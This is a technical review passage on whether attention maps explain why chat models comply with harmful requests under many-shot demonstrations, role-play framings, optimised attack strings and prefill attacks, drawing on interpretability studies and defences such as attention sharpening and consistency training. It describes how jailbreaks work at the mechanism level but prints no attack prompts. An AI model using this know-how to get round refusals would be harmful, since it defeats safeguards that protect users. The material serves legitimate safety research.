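Multiplying these matrices from layer to layer adds up the information along every path. Suppose that in layer 1 the request, treated here as a single token, gives half of its attention to the demonstrations, and the last position gives them none. In layer 2 the last position gives 0.8 of its attention to the request and none to the demonstrations. The path from the demonstrations to the request then carries 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the path from the request to the last position carries 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Their product is 0.10, so rollout traces 10 percent of the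 information at the last position to the demonstrations, although the layer 2 map shows no attention from that position to them.

For the verb model, rollout raised the correlation in the last layer from 0.29 to 0.71. It barely helped on a larger model that classifies the sentiment of reviews. Abnar and Zuidema used a different measure of importance for that model, and no method had a correlation above 0.14 in any layer they reported. They also warn that rollout favours early tokens in models where each position attends only to earlier ones, as in chat models. Because rollout uses only weights, it also treats attention to a sink as a real flow of information. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) describes later methods that apply rollout to scores based on vector lengths, which should reduce that problem.

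Elhage and colleagues point out that, besides copying in stages, an earlier head can affect a later one by changing its keys or queries, and so where it attends. Their example is the induction head, which finds what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It depends on a head in the previous layer that writes at each position which token came just before it. The induction head's query then matches that information. A map of the first head shows only that it attends one token back, not that the second head would fail without it. Similarly, a head that works entirely within the demonstrations, at positions long before the request, could allow a later head to find the right part of them.

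### What later layers do with a head's output

A head may copy large vectors from the demonstrations and still have little effect on the answer. Each head writes to a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands, and each later component reads only the parts that its own matrices pick out. If no later component reads what the head wrote, and that output doesn't directly affect the final scores, the information goes unused.

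Later layers may also cancel the information a head writes. Elhage and colleagues report hints of this. Some MLP neurons seemed to read in information and write out its negative, and some attention heads seemed to do the same at their own position. They suggest that these components clear space in the residual stream for other uses, perhaps only under certain conditions. This is evidence that cancellation is possible, but little evidence of how often it happens in a large chat model or whether it affects compliance.

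The formula with s_j does not cover this either, since it counts only the direct contribution to the final scores. A head might contribute +2.0 directly while an MLP in a later layer responds to the head's output by contributing −1.9, for a net effect of 0.1. The formula can also understate a head's effect. A head with almost no direct contribution might push a neuron in a later MLP just past its activation threshold, and the neuron might then raise the score a great deal.

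### Three heads in a worked example

Suppose a model has a compliance score of −3.0 on a harmful request without demonstrations, so it refuses, and a score of +2.0 with harmful demonstrations, so it complies. The total effect of the demonstrations is 5.0. Three heads produce all of it, and none of them adds anything to the score without the demonstrations. The attention masses below are measured at the last position of the prompt, and each head's contribution includes the effects of its output through later layers.

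| Head | Attention mass on the demonstrations | Added to the compliance score | Rank by attention | Rank by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.15 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 2.4 | 3 | 2 |

The three additions take the score from −3.0 to +2.0. Someone who used the attention map to pick the most important head would choose Head A, which accounts for 2 percent of the effect. The rank correlation between attention and effect is −0.5.

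Head A's small effect could have any of several causes. The head might attend mostly to punctuation and role markers, which have tiny value vectors. It might copy long vectors that carry the format of the replies, which the compliance score doesn't measure. Or it might push strongly towards compliance, but later layers cancel the effect. The attention map would be the same in each case.

Head B could be the head with 0.80 of its attention on the first token. It attends to the demonstrations far less than Head A does, but that attention raises the score by about 17 points per unit, compared with 0.125 for Head A.

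Head C attends mainly to the request tokens, to which earlier layers have already added information from the demonstrations. If it gives these tokens a weight of 0.60 and each unit of weight adds 4.0 to the score, the head adds 2.4. Without the demonstrations, the request tokens lack that information, so attending to them adds nothing. The head's weight of 0.05 on the demonstrations does not contribute to this difference. Head C depends on the demonstrations as completely as Head B does, but a researcher looking at its attention map would probably describe it as a head that processes the request.

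Each available correction would fix part of the ranking. Weighting by vector length would move Head A down if its value vectors are short, but not if it copies long vectors about format. It would also still attribute Head C's contribution to the request. Rollout could trace some of Head C's attention back to the demonstrations, but Head A's 0.80 would look as important as before. Neither method would detect a later layer cancelling Head A's output.

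## The argument from an attention map to a mechanism, premise by premise

Suppose a researcher records the attention weights at the end of a many-shot prompt and finds heads that give nearly all their weight to the harmful demonstrations. To conclude that these heads cause the compliance, the researcher needs four premises:

1. At the position where the reply begins, the heads give a lot of attention to the demonstrations.
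2. A head takes its information from the tokens it attends to.
3. That information settles whether the model complies.
4. With different attention, the model would have refused.

An attention map gives direct evidence only about premise 1, and even then we need a baseline to judge whether the amount of attention is large. The other premises concern what the attention weights do. Researchers have debated these premises since 2019, usually by asking whether attention explains a model's output, and mostly using small text classifiers rather than chat models.

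### How much attention is a lot

In a prompt with 64 demonstrations of 150 tokens each, followed by a 60-token request, the demonstrations make up 9,600 of the 9,660 tokens. A head that weighted every token equally would put 99.4 percent of its attention mass on them.

In this prompt, a head that puts 80 percent of its attention on the demonstrations still gives the average request token 40 times as much weight as the average demonstration token. The average request token gets 0.2 / 60, or about 0.0033, while the average demonstration token gets 0.8 / 9,600, or about 0.00008.

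Let r be the average weight on a demonstration token divided by the average weight on a request token, and let N_d and N_q be the numbers of demonstration and request tokens. If m is the attention mass on the demonstrations and the rest goes to the request, then

m / (1 − m) = r · N_d / N_q

| Demonstrations | Mass if r = 1 (uniform attention) | Mass if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4% | 20.0% |
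| 4 | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| 64 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| 256 | 99.8% | 98.5% |

The last column describes a head that always gives each request token ten times as much attention as each demonstration token. Its attention mass on the demonstrations still climbs from 20 to 98.5 percent because there are more of them. Compliance also tends to rise with the number of harmful demonstrations, so attention mass and compliance would correlate across prompts of different lengths even if the head had no effect on compliance.

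Reporting r instead of the attention mass removes this effect if the researcher first excludes attention sinks, which can distort either number. Comparing harmful demonstrations with benign ones of the same number and length is better still, because both prompts then have the same uniform baseline.

Averaging over heads can also hide large differences between them. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Gender words such as "she" and "Ms." made up 6.5 percent of the text. At the position BERT uses for its decision, these words received an average of 13.9 percent of the attention across heads, about twice what they would receive if attention were spread evenly, but the largest share from any single head was 99.7 percent.

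Averaging over heads can hide a large change in a few of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so if switching from benign to harmful demonstrations raised the attention mass of ten heads from 0.2 to 0.9, the average would rise by only 0.007. The maximum can be high even when the demonstrations have no special effect, because at least one of the 1,024 heads will probably give almost all its attention to any large block of text. When the baseline is already 99.4 percent, a maximum near 100 percent is uninformative. In the single-layer model that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, the average over heads roughly tracked some gradient-based measures of a token's influence and the maximum did not, but they caution that this may not hold in deeper models. It is safer to report each head separately against the baseline.

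### Whether the information comes from the attended tokens

Premise 2 is true by construction for positions, since a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. But a position can hold information from other tokens, so the premise may be false for the tokens printed on the map. The classifier experiments give some idea of how much this affects a model's decisions.

In most of these classifiers, an encoder turns each word into a vector, an attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer computes the classification from that average. The encoder is often a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word in both directions and keeps a running memory. The vector for any word can therefore contain information from anywhere in the text.

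Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared recurrent encoders with a simple encoder that processes each word on its own. They measured each word's importance by its gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. They computed the rank correlation between importance and attention. Average correlations for their classification, question-answering and inference tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with recurrent encoders and from 0.48 to 0.84 with the simple encoder. Measuring importance by deleting one word at a time gave similarly low correlations for the recurrent encoders.

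Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words might add noise to such a correlation. They reply that noise should also have lowered the correlations for the simple encoder and weakened the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was generally much closer. So much of the problem probably comes from information being mixed before the attention layer.

Pruthi and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained models to recognise a person's gender from biographies in which pronouns revealed the answer, and penalised the models during training for attending to the pronouns. Afterwards they set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The recurrent model still classified over 99 percent of the biographies correctly, while a model trained on text without the pronouns reached only 63.3 percent. Information from the pronouns must therefore have reached the decision through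 neighbouring positions. A model with no encoder, which cannot pass information between positions, fell to about 50 percent once its attention to the pronouns was zero.

The penalty pushed the recurrent model towards the detour, so the result shows how much information can travel this way, not how much usually does. Still, the model clearly depends on words that its attention map leaves blank.

### Whether that information settles the output

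A head might copy real information from the demonstrations without that information changing the model's output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the equivalent possibility in classifiers that sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. They set the attention weight on one item (a sentence of the document, in their main model) to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed.

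Removing the most heavily weighted sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights were somewhat informative. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification, even though most documents had ten or fewer sentences. In another 8 to 12 percent, removing the top sentence changed it and removing the random one did not. Removing the top sentence often had nearly the same effect on the output as removing the random one, even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher.

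Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the classification changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient, which is how strongly the decision responded to a small change in each weight. For every model with an encoder, the number of documents in which the gradient order needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number in which the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Classifications also changed much sooner when the encoder combined only neighbouring words than when a recurrent network had spread information through the whole text.

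Serrano and Smith's results are strong evidence against using attention weights to pick out which demonstration or token mattered, but weaker evidence against the claim that attention to the demonstrations as a block causes compliance. They point out that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. A many-shot prompt is at least as redundant. If a model complies after 64 harmful demonstrations, it will probably comply after 63, so removing attention to the most attended demonstration may change nothing, even if attention to the whole set causes all of the compliance.

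Some later evidence is more favorable to using attention weights as explanations. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) estimated the mutual information between the vectors entering the attention layer and the model's output, that is, how much knowing one reveals about the other. With a recurrent encoder and additive attention, an older form, the vectors with the highest weights also tended to be the most informative. This is less reassuring for chat models because the result was weaker for dot-product attention, the kind they use, and the order of the weights became unreliable when the weights were nearly equal. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, most weights are close to zero and therefore close to each other.

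Mutual information is also only a correlation, and a vector that carries nothing but the format of the replies could score highly on it.

### Whether different attention would have changed the answer

Premise 4 is a claim about what would have happened under other conditions, so recording attention weights can't test it. Jain and Wallace tested it in two ways. In the first, they shuffled the attention weights among the words of a text 100 times and changed nothing else in the model. In one negative film review, the word "waste" received much of the attention. The model rated the review 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive, and shuffling typically changed this rating by 0.006.

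They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the film review, these weights moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and left the rating at 0.01. For many texts in most of their datasets, they found weights that differed from the originals by almost the maximum possible amount. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records. When the model had classified a record as positive, changing the attention usually changed the output, probably because a few words in such a record are nearly decisive.

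Jain and Wallace concluded that an attention heat map should not be presented as the reason for a prediction. However, their search has a logical gap as a test of premise 4. Suppose a head attends to three tokens, which contribute 4, 2 and 0 to the compliance score per unit of attention weight, and the rest of the model contributes −1. The model complies when the total is above zero.

| Weights on the three tokens | Head's contribution | Compliance score | Result |
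|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 1 | complies |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | complies |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | refuses |

The first two rows put weight on entirely different tokens but give the same score, so a search like Jain and Wallace's would find the second row as an alternative attention map with the same output. The last row shows that the head's attention still determines whether this model complies. Premise 4 requires a comparison with the attention the head would have had in the comparison context, so another set of weights that gives the same output neither refutes nor supports it.

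### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found but disputed their experiments with alternative weights. A trained model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace instead picked new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce them. Attention can also be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

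Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all of which they ran on recurrent classifiers.

To test whether the models needed attention at all, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained Jain and Wallace's models with uniform attention. Accuracy barely fell on two news-classification tasks, so they dropped those datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain a decision that doesn't need it. This weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence, since shuffling weights that a model barely uses will have little effect.

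"Attention is not not Explanation" tests how much attention weights vary by training the same model from eight different random starting points. The weights were similar each time on short film reviews, but they varied widely on hospital records of patients without diabetes. Finding very different weights for such a record is therefore less surprising than it looks.

One experiment tested whether the recurrent model's attention weights are useful to another model by imposing them on a simpler model that processes each word separately. On all four datasets, the simpler model performed better with these weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned for itself. If the recurrent model's weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped.

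**Can a trained model produce the alternative weights?** They trained a second model to match the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This is much harder across a whole dataset than finding new weights for one text at a time, but the second model kept its accuracy while its attention moved more than halfway to the maximum possible difference. But when they imposed its weights on the simpler model, the results were usually poor.

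The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Recurrent model, own weights | Recurrent model, uniform weights | Simpler model, uniform weights | Simpler model, weights from the recurrent model | Simpler model, weights from the adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
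| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The diabetes results are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that attention weights are arbitrary. Anaemia is the exception, because the adversarial weights were just as useful there. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few informative words dominate those records, which makes it hard to train a model that ignores them.

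Their tests show that the learned attention weights contain information about which words matter for a task. They argue that whether this makes the weights an explanation depends on what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation is a reasonable account that makes sense to a person, and several accounts can be plausible at once. A faithful explanation has to describe how the model actually reached its output. They think the dispute doesn't affect earlier work that used attention for plausible explanations, but say that their adversarial models should make anyone looking for the one true, faithful account cautious.

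Saying that a model "looked at" the harmful demonstrations and then complied may be a plausible explanation, but claiming that particular heads caused the compliance requires a faithful one. The two sides disagree less on that question than their titles suggest. Both accept that quite different attention maps can accompany the same predictions, and neither claims to have shown that a high attention weight identifies a cause.

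Pruthi and colleagues strengthened the case against faithfulness with the attention penalty described above. Their models actually used the altered weights, unlike the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace. In the surgeon task, the penalty lowered a recurrent model's attention to gender words from 50.3 to 0.08 percent, while accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent. A model trained without gender words reached only 93.3 percent. BERT gave the same result, even when they penalised the head with the most attention to gender words instead of the average across heads. In one task, the smaller models could not reduce their attention without losing accuracy, but BERT could.

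They then showed three graduate students predictions from the recurrent models, with the most attended words highlighted. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, although both models relied on it. The sample was tiny, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

The experiment matters here because it shows that words with low attention weights can still affect a model's output. When a model could not pass the information to neighbouring words, the vectors for the penalised words grew longer during training, which made up for their small weights. Nobody has suggested, however, that developers train chat models to hide their attention.

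### From recurrent classifiers to large language models

The numbers in these studies should not be applied to chat models. A recurrent classifier typically has one set of attention weights per text, and the result feeds directly into its final layer. Llama-3.1-8B has over a thousand heads, and the output of most of them passes through many more layers before it affects the reply. Jain and Wallace, as well as Serrano and Smith, warned that other forms of attention might behave differently. A chat model also keeps each token's own information in the residual stream, which may tie positions to their tokens more closely than a recurrent network does.

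The reasons behind the results apply to chat models better than the results themselves do. Information moves between positions in chat models too, a small attention weight can be paired with a long vector, and removing one piece of evidence can look harmless when other evidence duplicates it. A chat model also has more parts that could compensate for a change in attention. Lopardo and colleagues describe theoretical work in which a transformer, the type of network behind chat models, learned the topics of documents almost optimally with uniform attention because other parts of the network compensated. They also describe work in which the attention in one layer could be nearly random while the network still performed a formal language task accurately.

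More recently, *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang et al., NeurIPS 2025 main track) tested attribution methods on language models with long prompts. These methods score each token of the prompt for its influence on the output. Each test prompt hid a sentence with an invented password in a long passage of unrelated text and asked for the password at the end. When the model answered correctly, a good method should have credited only the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

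| Model and prompt length | Equal score for every token | Best of six earlier methods | Attention bias optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | 7.5% | 21.2% | 41.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | 1.9% | 6.6% | 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | 7.2% | 20.4% | 45.3% |
| Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens | 0.7% | 5.6% | 15.4% |

Each percentage is the share of the total score that went to the relevant text. At 10,000 tokens, the best earlier method, AT2, gave over 94 percent of its score to text unrelated to the password. In an example with a shorter prompt, AT2 placed much of the misdirected score on punctuation and common words such as "the". None of the six methods is a plain attention map, although AT2 and AtMan build on attention.

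Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe this as an error that grows with the length of the prompt. Much of the growth comes from the same arithmetic as in the uniform baseline. In Mistral-7B, AT2 gave the average relevant token about 3 times the score of the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and about 8 times at 10,000. By this measure it distinguished them better in the longer prompt, but over ten times as many irrelevant tokens contributed to the total. Adding up scores over a long block of text can therefore still make the block seem important, and harmful demonstrations are usually by far the longest block in the prompt.

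Their alternative, attention bias optimisation, intervenes on attention instead of recording it. They gave a model three contradictory passwords, and it preferred the first. They then added a growing bias to the query-key matches for the sentence with the second password, before the softmax turned them into weights. The probability of the second password rose from about 14 to about 40 percent, and it became the model's answer. This is direct evidence that changing attention can change what a modern language model writes.

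The method gives every token in the prompt one adjustable bias, shared by all heads and layers, and searches for a small set of biases that makes the model's actual output more probable. Each token's bias is its score, and tokens with a large bias count as important. In a separate check, the researchers deleted the 95 percent of tokens with the lowest scores from long question-answering prompts. Qwen3-14B then answered 51.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 36.2 percent when they used AT2 to choose the deletions.

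That is a clear improvement, though on the password test the method still gave most of its score to irrelevant text. A large bias shows that the output would become more probable if the model attended more to a token, but establishing a causal pathway requires evidence that the model relied on that token when it ran undisturbed. In one of the paper's examples, a model got an arithmetic problem wrong because it had overlooked the word "remaining", and it reached the right answer once the researchers increased the attention to that word. The word apparently had very little influence in the original run, even though it could have had a great deal. Since all heads share the same bias, the method also cannot identify which of them carries the effect.

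Zhang, Zhu and colleagues make a related argument about models that process images as well as text. In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, they argue that attention weights alone do not reliably separate these models' correct outputs from invented ones, so they combine the weights with gradients.

### What an attention map can support

An attention map is easy to compute and can suggest where to look. If a head's r is ten times higher for harmful demonstrations than for the same number of benign ones of equal length, that head is a reasonable candidate for an experiment. Some patterns, such as that of an induction head, also suggest a specific mechanism to test. Lopardo and colleagues mention a survey that found that the usefulness of attention depends heavily on the task, and that grammatical structure is among the better cases. Attention seems less promising for studying whether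 a model will refuse, because the relevant information need not be located at any particular word.

A map can also rule out some direct routes, if the researcher measures the length of the copied vectors as well. The vector that a head copies from the demonstrations can be no longer than

m · L

where m is the head's attention mass on the demonstrations and L is the length of the longest vector it could copy from any of their tokens. With m = 0.001 and L = 20, the limit is 0.02. If the residual stream at that position has a length of 50, later layers would have to be extraordinarily sensitive for such a small addition to matter. Without L, the low mass proves little, as the lengthened vectors in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment show. The limits also add up over heads, so a thousand heads that each copy very little could still copy a good deal together.

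Even a very low limit rules out only direct copying from the demonstrations to that position. The demonstrations may still change what the head copies from the request, or where in the request it attends. But if the combined limit for all heads at the last position is negligible, the demonstrations' effect must come through other positions, most likely the tokens of the request or the markers around it, and those are the positions to intervene on.

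## Attention measures tested on prompts that end in compliance or refusal

If attention to the text before a harmful request causes compliance, the model should perhaps attend to that text more when it complies than when it refuses. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* and did not find it. Their prompts used jailbreak framings, mostly role-play instructions to act as a character without restrictions, and contained no demonstrations.

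They first hypothesized that the tokens of the request attend too much to the framing, which changes the information those tokens carry and biases the model towards compliance. They call this wrapper leakage. If so, the heads that attend most to the framing should cause compliance, and suppressing that attention should reduce compliance.

### The same attention in both outcomes

Gautam and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set, and combined each with several jailbreak framings and, as a control, with harmless instructions. They ran the prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a judge model labelled the replies. For each model, they kept only the requests it refused without any framing, which left 198 for Qwen, 130 for Llama and 32 for Mistral.

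The main measure was attention from the request's tokens to the framing, relative to their attention to the request itself. The researchers also measured how evenly the heads spread their attention, how much went to the first token or to nearby tokens, and how much the framing changed the size of the queries, keys and values.

The jailbreak framings drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model then complied or refused. The changes in the queries, keys and values were large but nearly identical in the two groups. None of the other measures reliably distinguished compliance from refusal.

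This is good evidence that the shift in attention is not sufficient for compliance, since the models often refused despite it, but it leaves open whether the shift is necessary. Suppose requests without a framing have compliance scores spread evenly from −7 to −1, the shift adds 4 to each score, and the model complies when the result is above 0. With the framing, the model complies with the half that started above −4 and refuses the rest. The shift is necessary here, because the model would refuse every request without it, even though attention is the same in both halves. Testing necessity requires runs in which the framing is present but attention doesn't move towards it.

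Comparing runs that complied with runs that refused also differs from measuring the total effect. The first is a way to examine why a framing works on some requests and fails on others, while the second compares requests with and without the framing. Attention and compliance did rise together when the framing was added, because the researchers had kept only requests that the model refused without it.

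The measures were also fairly coarse. The researchers compared attention by layer, and averaging could have hidden a large difference in a single head. They also pooled the different framings when they compared the queries, keys and values. They compared the size of the changes but not their direction, even though two changes of equal size can push the compliance score in opposite directions.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to demonstrations. They give the model examples of how to behave rather than instructions, and they are usually much longer than a framing, so the heads involved could be quite different.

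### Attention to the request during an attack

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) report findings that seem to contradict this result, and they did test many-shot prompts. They divided the attention mass on the harmful request by its value when the request stood alone. In one automated attack that gradually optimises a string of text after the request, the median ratio in Gemma2-9B fell from about 0.8 at the start to about 0.3 at the end.

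Many-shot prompts don't have such stages, so Hu and colleagues created them by replacing all, half, a quarter, an eighth or none of the preceding text with the letter "x". As they kept more of the original text, compliance rose and attention to the request fell. They report the same pattern for four models and three kinds of attack.

The two studies are compatible. Hu and colleagues compared stages of an attack, and a stage with more of the original demonstrations could lower attention to the request and raise compliance by separate routes. Gautam and colleagues compared outcomes among prompts that all had a framing. Hu and colleagues replaced tokens instead of deleting them, which kept the prompt at about the same length, so the fall in attention isn't just an effect of a longer prompt. But almost any meaningful text probably draws more attention than a row of x's, so restoring benign demonstrations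 might have lowered attention to the request just as much, a comparison Hu and colleagues didn't make.

They also intervened on attention by dividing the query-key scores by a number T below 1 before the softmax. This concentrates each head's attention on the tokens with the highest scores. If one token has a score of 3 and 20 others have a score of 0, setting T to 0.5 raises the first token's weight from 0.50 to 0.95. This intervention reduced compliance on a set of jailbreak prompts, including many-shot ones, and the models kept most of their quality on ordinary requests.

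This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the intervention changed attention and compliance changed with it, but it doesn't identify the causal pathway. Hu and colleagues suggest that heads may concentrate either on the harmful request, which triggers a refusal, or on the surrounding text, so that the model loses track of the request and writes something harmless. The intervention also sharpened every head at once.

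### One prompt and a hundred answers

In their second experiment, Gautam and colleagues used a single prompt, a harmful request in a role-play framing, and sampled 100 replies from each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Because models choose tokens partly at random, the same prompt led to compliance in some runs and refusal in others.

They recorded the models' internal states at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the reply. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to predict whether the run would end in compliance. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random complying run above a random refusing one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

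The probes did well in Llama and Gemma, especially on the residual stream and MLP outputs. The signal was stronger in Llama's late layers and in Gemma's early and middle layers. It was much weaker in Mistral, but that result is hard to interpret because most of Mistral's runs had the same outcome. The researchers took these results as evidence against a simple explanation based on attention to the framing.

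When a model is run 100 times on the same prompt, every attention weight on the prompt is the same in all 100 runs. The runs diverge only when the model samples the first token of the reply, so no measurement on the prompt could predict which runs would comply, even if attention to the framing was a cause. If that attention raised the chance of compliance from 5 to 50 percent, it did so equally in every run.

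Prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the assistant's reply, are another example of this. Prompt tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the inserted words do not change attention within the prompt. Yet in Gautam and colleagues' tests, the inserted words raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate by 52 percentage points.

Their one comparison of attention during the replies was also a weak test. They split each head's attention into three shares, for the framing, the request and everything else, and computed the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the attention is spread. A head with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has the same entropy as one with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, although the first attends mainly to the framing and the second mainly to the request.

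### Predicting compliance and causing it

The probes might have worked simply because a reply has usually begun either to refuse or to answer by the tenth token, and the internal states contain those words. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises this problem for probes that seem to detect a model's final answer while it is still reasoning, but may be detecting an answer that the model is about to mention. In an exploratory test, swapping internal states greatly changed which answer the model mentioned next, but changed the eventual answer in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without the swap.

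Overfitting is another concern. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs, one for each entry of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, can usually fit even random labels perfectly on 100 runs. A high AUC is therefore informative only on runs the probe wasn't trained on, and Gautam and colleagues don't describe how they split their runs.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) applies probes to the prompt before the model has written anything, so the probes cannot rely on the words of the reply. Across different prompts, they predicted with high accuracy whether a jailbreak would succeed. The researchers then used the probes to alter the models' internal states. Non-linear probes were more effective for raising or lowering the success rate, so at least some of what they detected can be used to change the outcome as well as predict it.

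A feature that predicts a model's behaviour well doesn't necessarily cause it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether a model is telling the truth. The internal features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily those that affected the model's behaviour, and telling them apart required interventions. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, similarly found that a probe could decode the choice between complying and refusing in small models from one family, but no single direction could steer it.

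The part of the model where information is easiest to read may also differ from the part that acts on it. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined 18 models, each before and after training as an assistant. In all 36 versions, probes told harmful from harmless requests more accurately from attention outputs than from MLP outputs. The researchers then measured how much each output raised the scores of words that begin a refusal, relative to words that begin an answer, and compared the increase on harmful and harmless requests. In all 18 assistants, the MLPs contributed more to this difference than attention did.

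Assistant training increased the MLPs' contribution in every pair but did not systematically make harmfulness easier to read. So a model can have information that a request is harmful long before it has learned to refuse. The refusal measure is also observational, since it converts the middle-layer residual stream directly into word scores, and later layers might still change the result. Weng and colleagues did not study demonstrations, but their results make it plausible that attention brings in information relevant to refusal while MLPs are mainly responsible for turning it into a reply.

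### Adjusting heads and removing them

In their third experiment, Gautam and colleagues intervened on attention heads. They either added a bias to a head's query-key scores or multiplied its output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, and compared these soft changes with head ablation, which sets the output to zero.

They ranked attention heads by how much the length of each head's output changed, how much the output varied, and how large its biggest changes at individual tokens were. They narrowed down the candidates by trying ablations on a training set of prompts, then tested the chosen heads on new jailbreak prompts, with which the model complied 74 percent of the time without intervention.

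The soft changes had weak and inconsistent effects, even on heads whose ablation mattered. Ablating the top-ranked heads cut compliance much more, and ranking heads by change in output length worked best. The same ablations left the models' behaviour on benign prompts close to normal, so they did not make the models refuse everything. The researchers still call ablation a coarse edit.

These results don't test the original prediction very well, because none of the rankings used attention weights. The heads that lowered compliance when ablated may or may not have attended strongly to the framing. The closest test was the bias on the query-key matches, which changed where the heads attended. Its weak effect is some evidence that where those heads attend isn't important, although other heads could have supplied the same information.

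A threshold might explain why soft changes and ablation have different effects. Suppose the model complies when its compliance score is above 0, and the chosen heads contribute 3 to a total score of 2. Halving their outputs lowers the score to 0.5 and the model still complies, while removing them lowers it to −1 and the model refuses. But a threshold wouldn't easily explain effects in inconsistent directions. Setting a head to zero may also disrupt the model in ways largely unrelated to what the head normally copies.

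Gautam and colleagues conclude that the experiments point to a more distributed mechanism than wrapper leakage. The failure of the layer-by-layer attention measures fits that view, but ablating a selected set of heads has a large effect, which suggests, if anything, that part of the mechanism is concentrated.

### Training a model to keep its attention constant

The paper is mainly about consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a request the same way with and without added text. One version trains the model to give the same output, another to keep the same internal states in its MLPs, and a third, attention consistency training, to keep the same attention weights. If attention to the added text causes compliance, attention consistency training should restore refusals.

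It runs the original model on the plain request and the model being trained on the request with added text. For each layer, head and shared token, it compares the two sets of attention weights, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_j·log(p_j / m_j) + ½ Σ q_j·log(q_j / m_j), where m_j = (p_j + q_j) / 2

This is zero when the two sets are identical and largest when their weight is on entirely different tokens. Training reduces its average over all layers, heads and shared tokens.

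The table gives the compliance rate before and after attention training on three sets of test prompts, with 100 prompts from each.

| Model | ClearHarm | JBB | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51% → 23% | 42% → 11% | 32% → 21% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49% → 24% | 34% → 14% | 29% → 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 31% | 19% → 17% | 31% → 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% → 30% | 20% → 18% | 17% → 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% → 27% | 2% → 22% | 5% → 25% |

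With 100 prompts, a change of less than about 13 points could well be due to chance. The large reductions in the Gemma models and the increases in Qwen3-4B are probably real, but the changes in Llama and Qwen3-8B are too small to interpret. The five-model average hides these differences. On ClearHarm, average compliance falls from 35 to 27 percent even though compliance in Qwen3-4B more than quadruples.

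Qwen3-4B refused almost everything before training, so it had little room to improve. It also had less training data, because the researchers trained each model only on requests that it refused on their own but answered when text was added. That left 65 requests for Qwen3-4B and between 137 and 175 for each of the others. All five models trained for the same number of steps, so Qwen3-4B may have overfitted. Still, if the training did keep its attention constant, constant attention was not enough to preserve its refusals.

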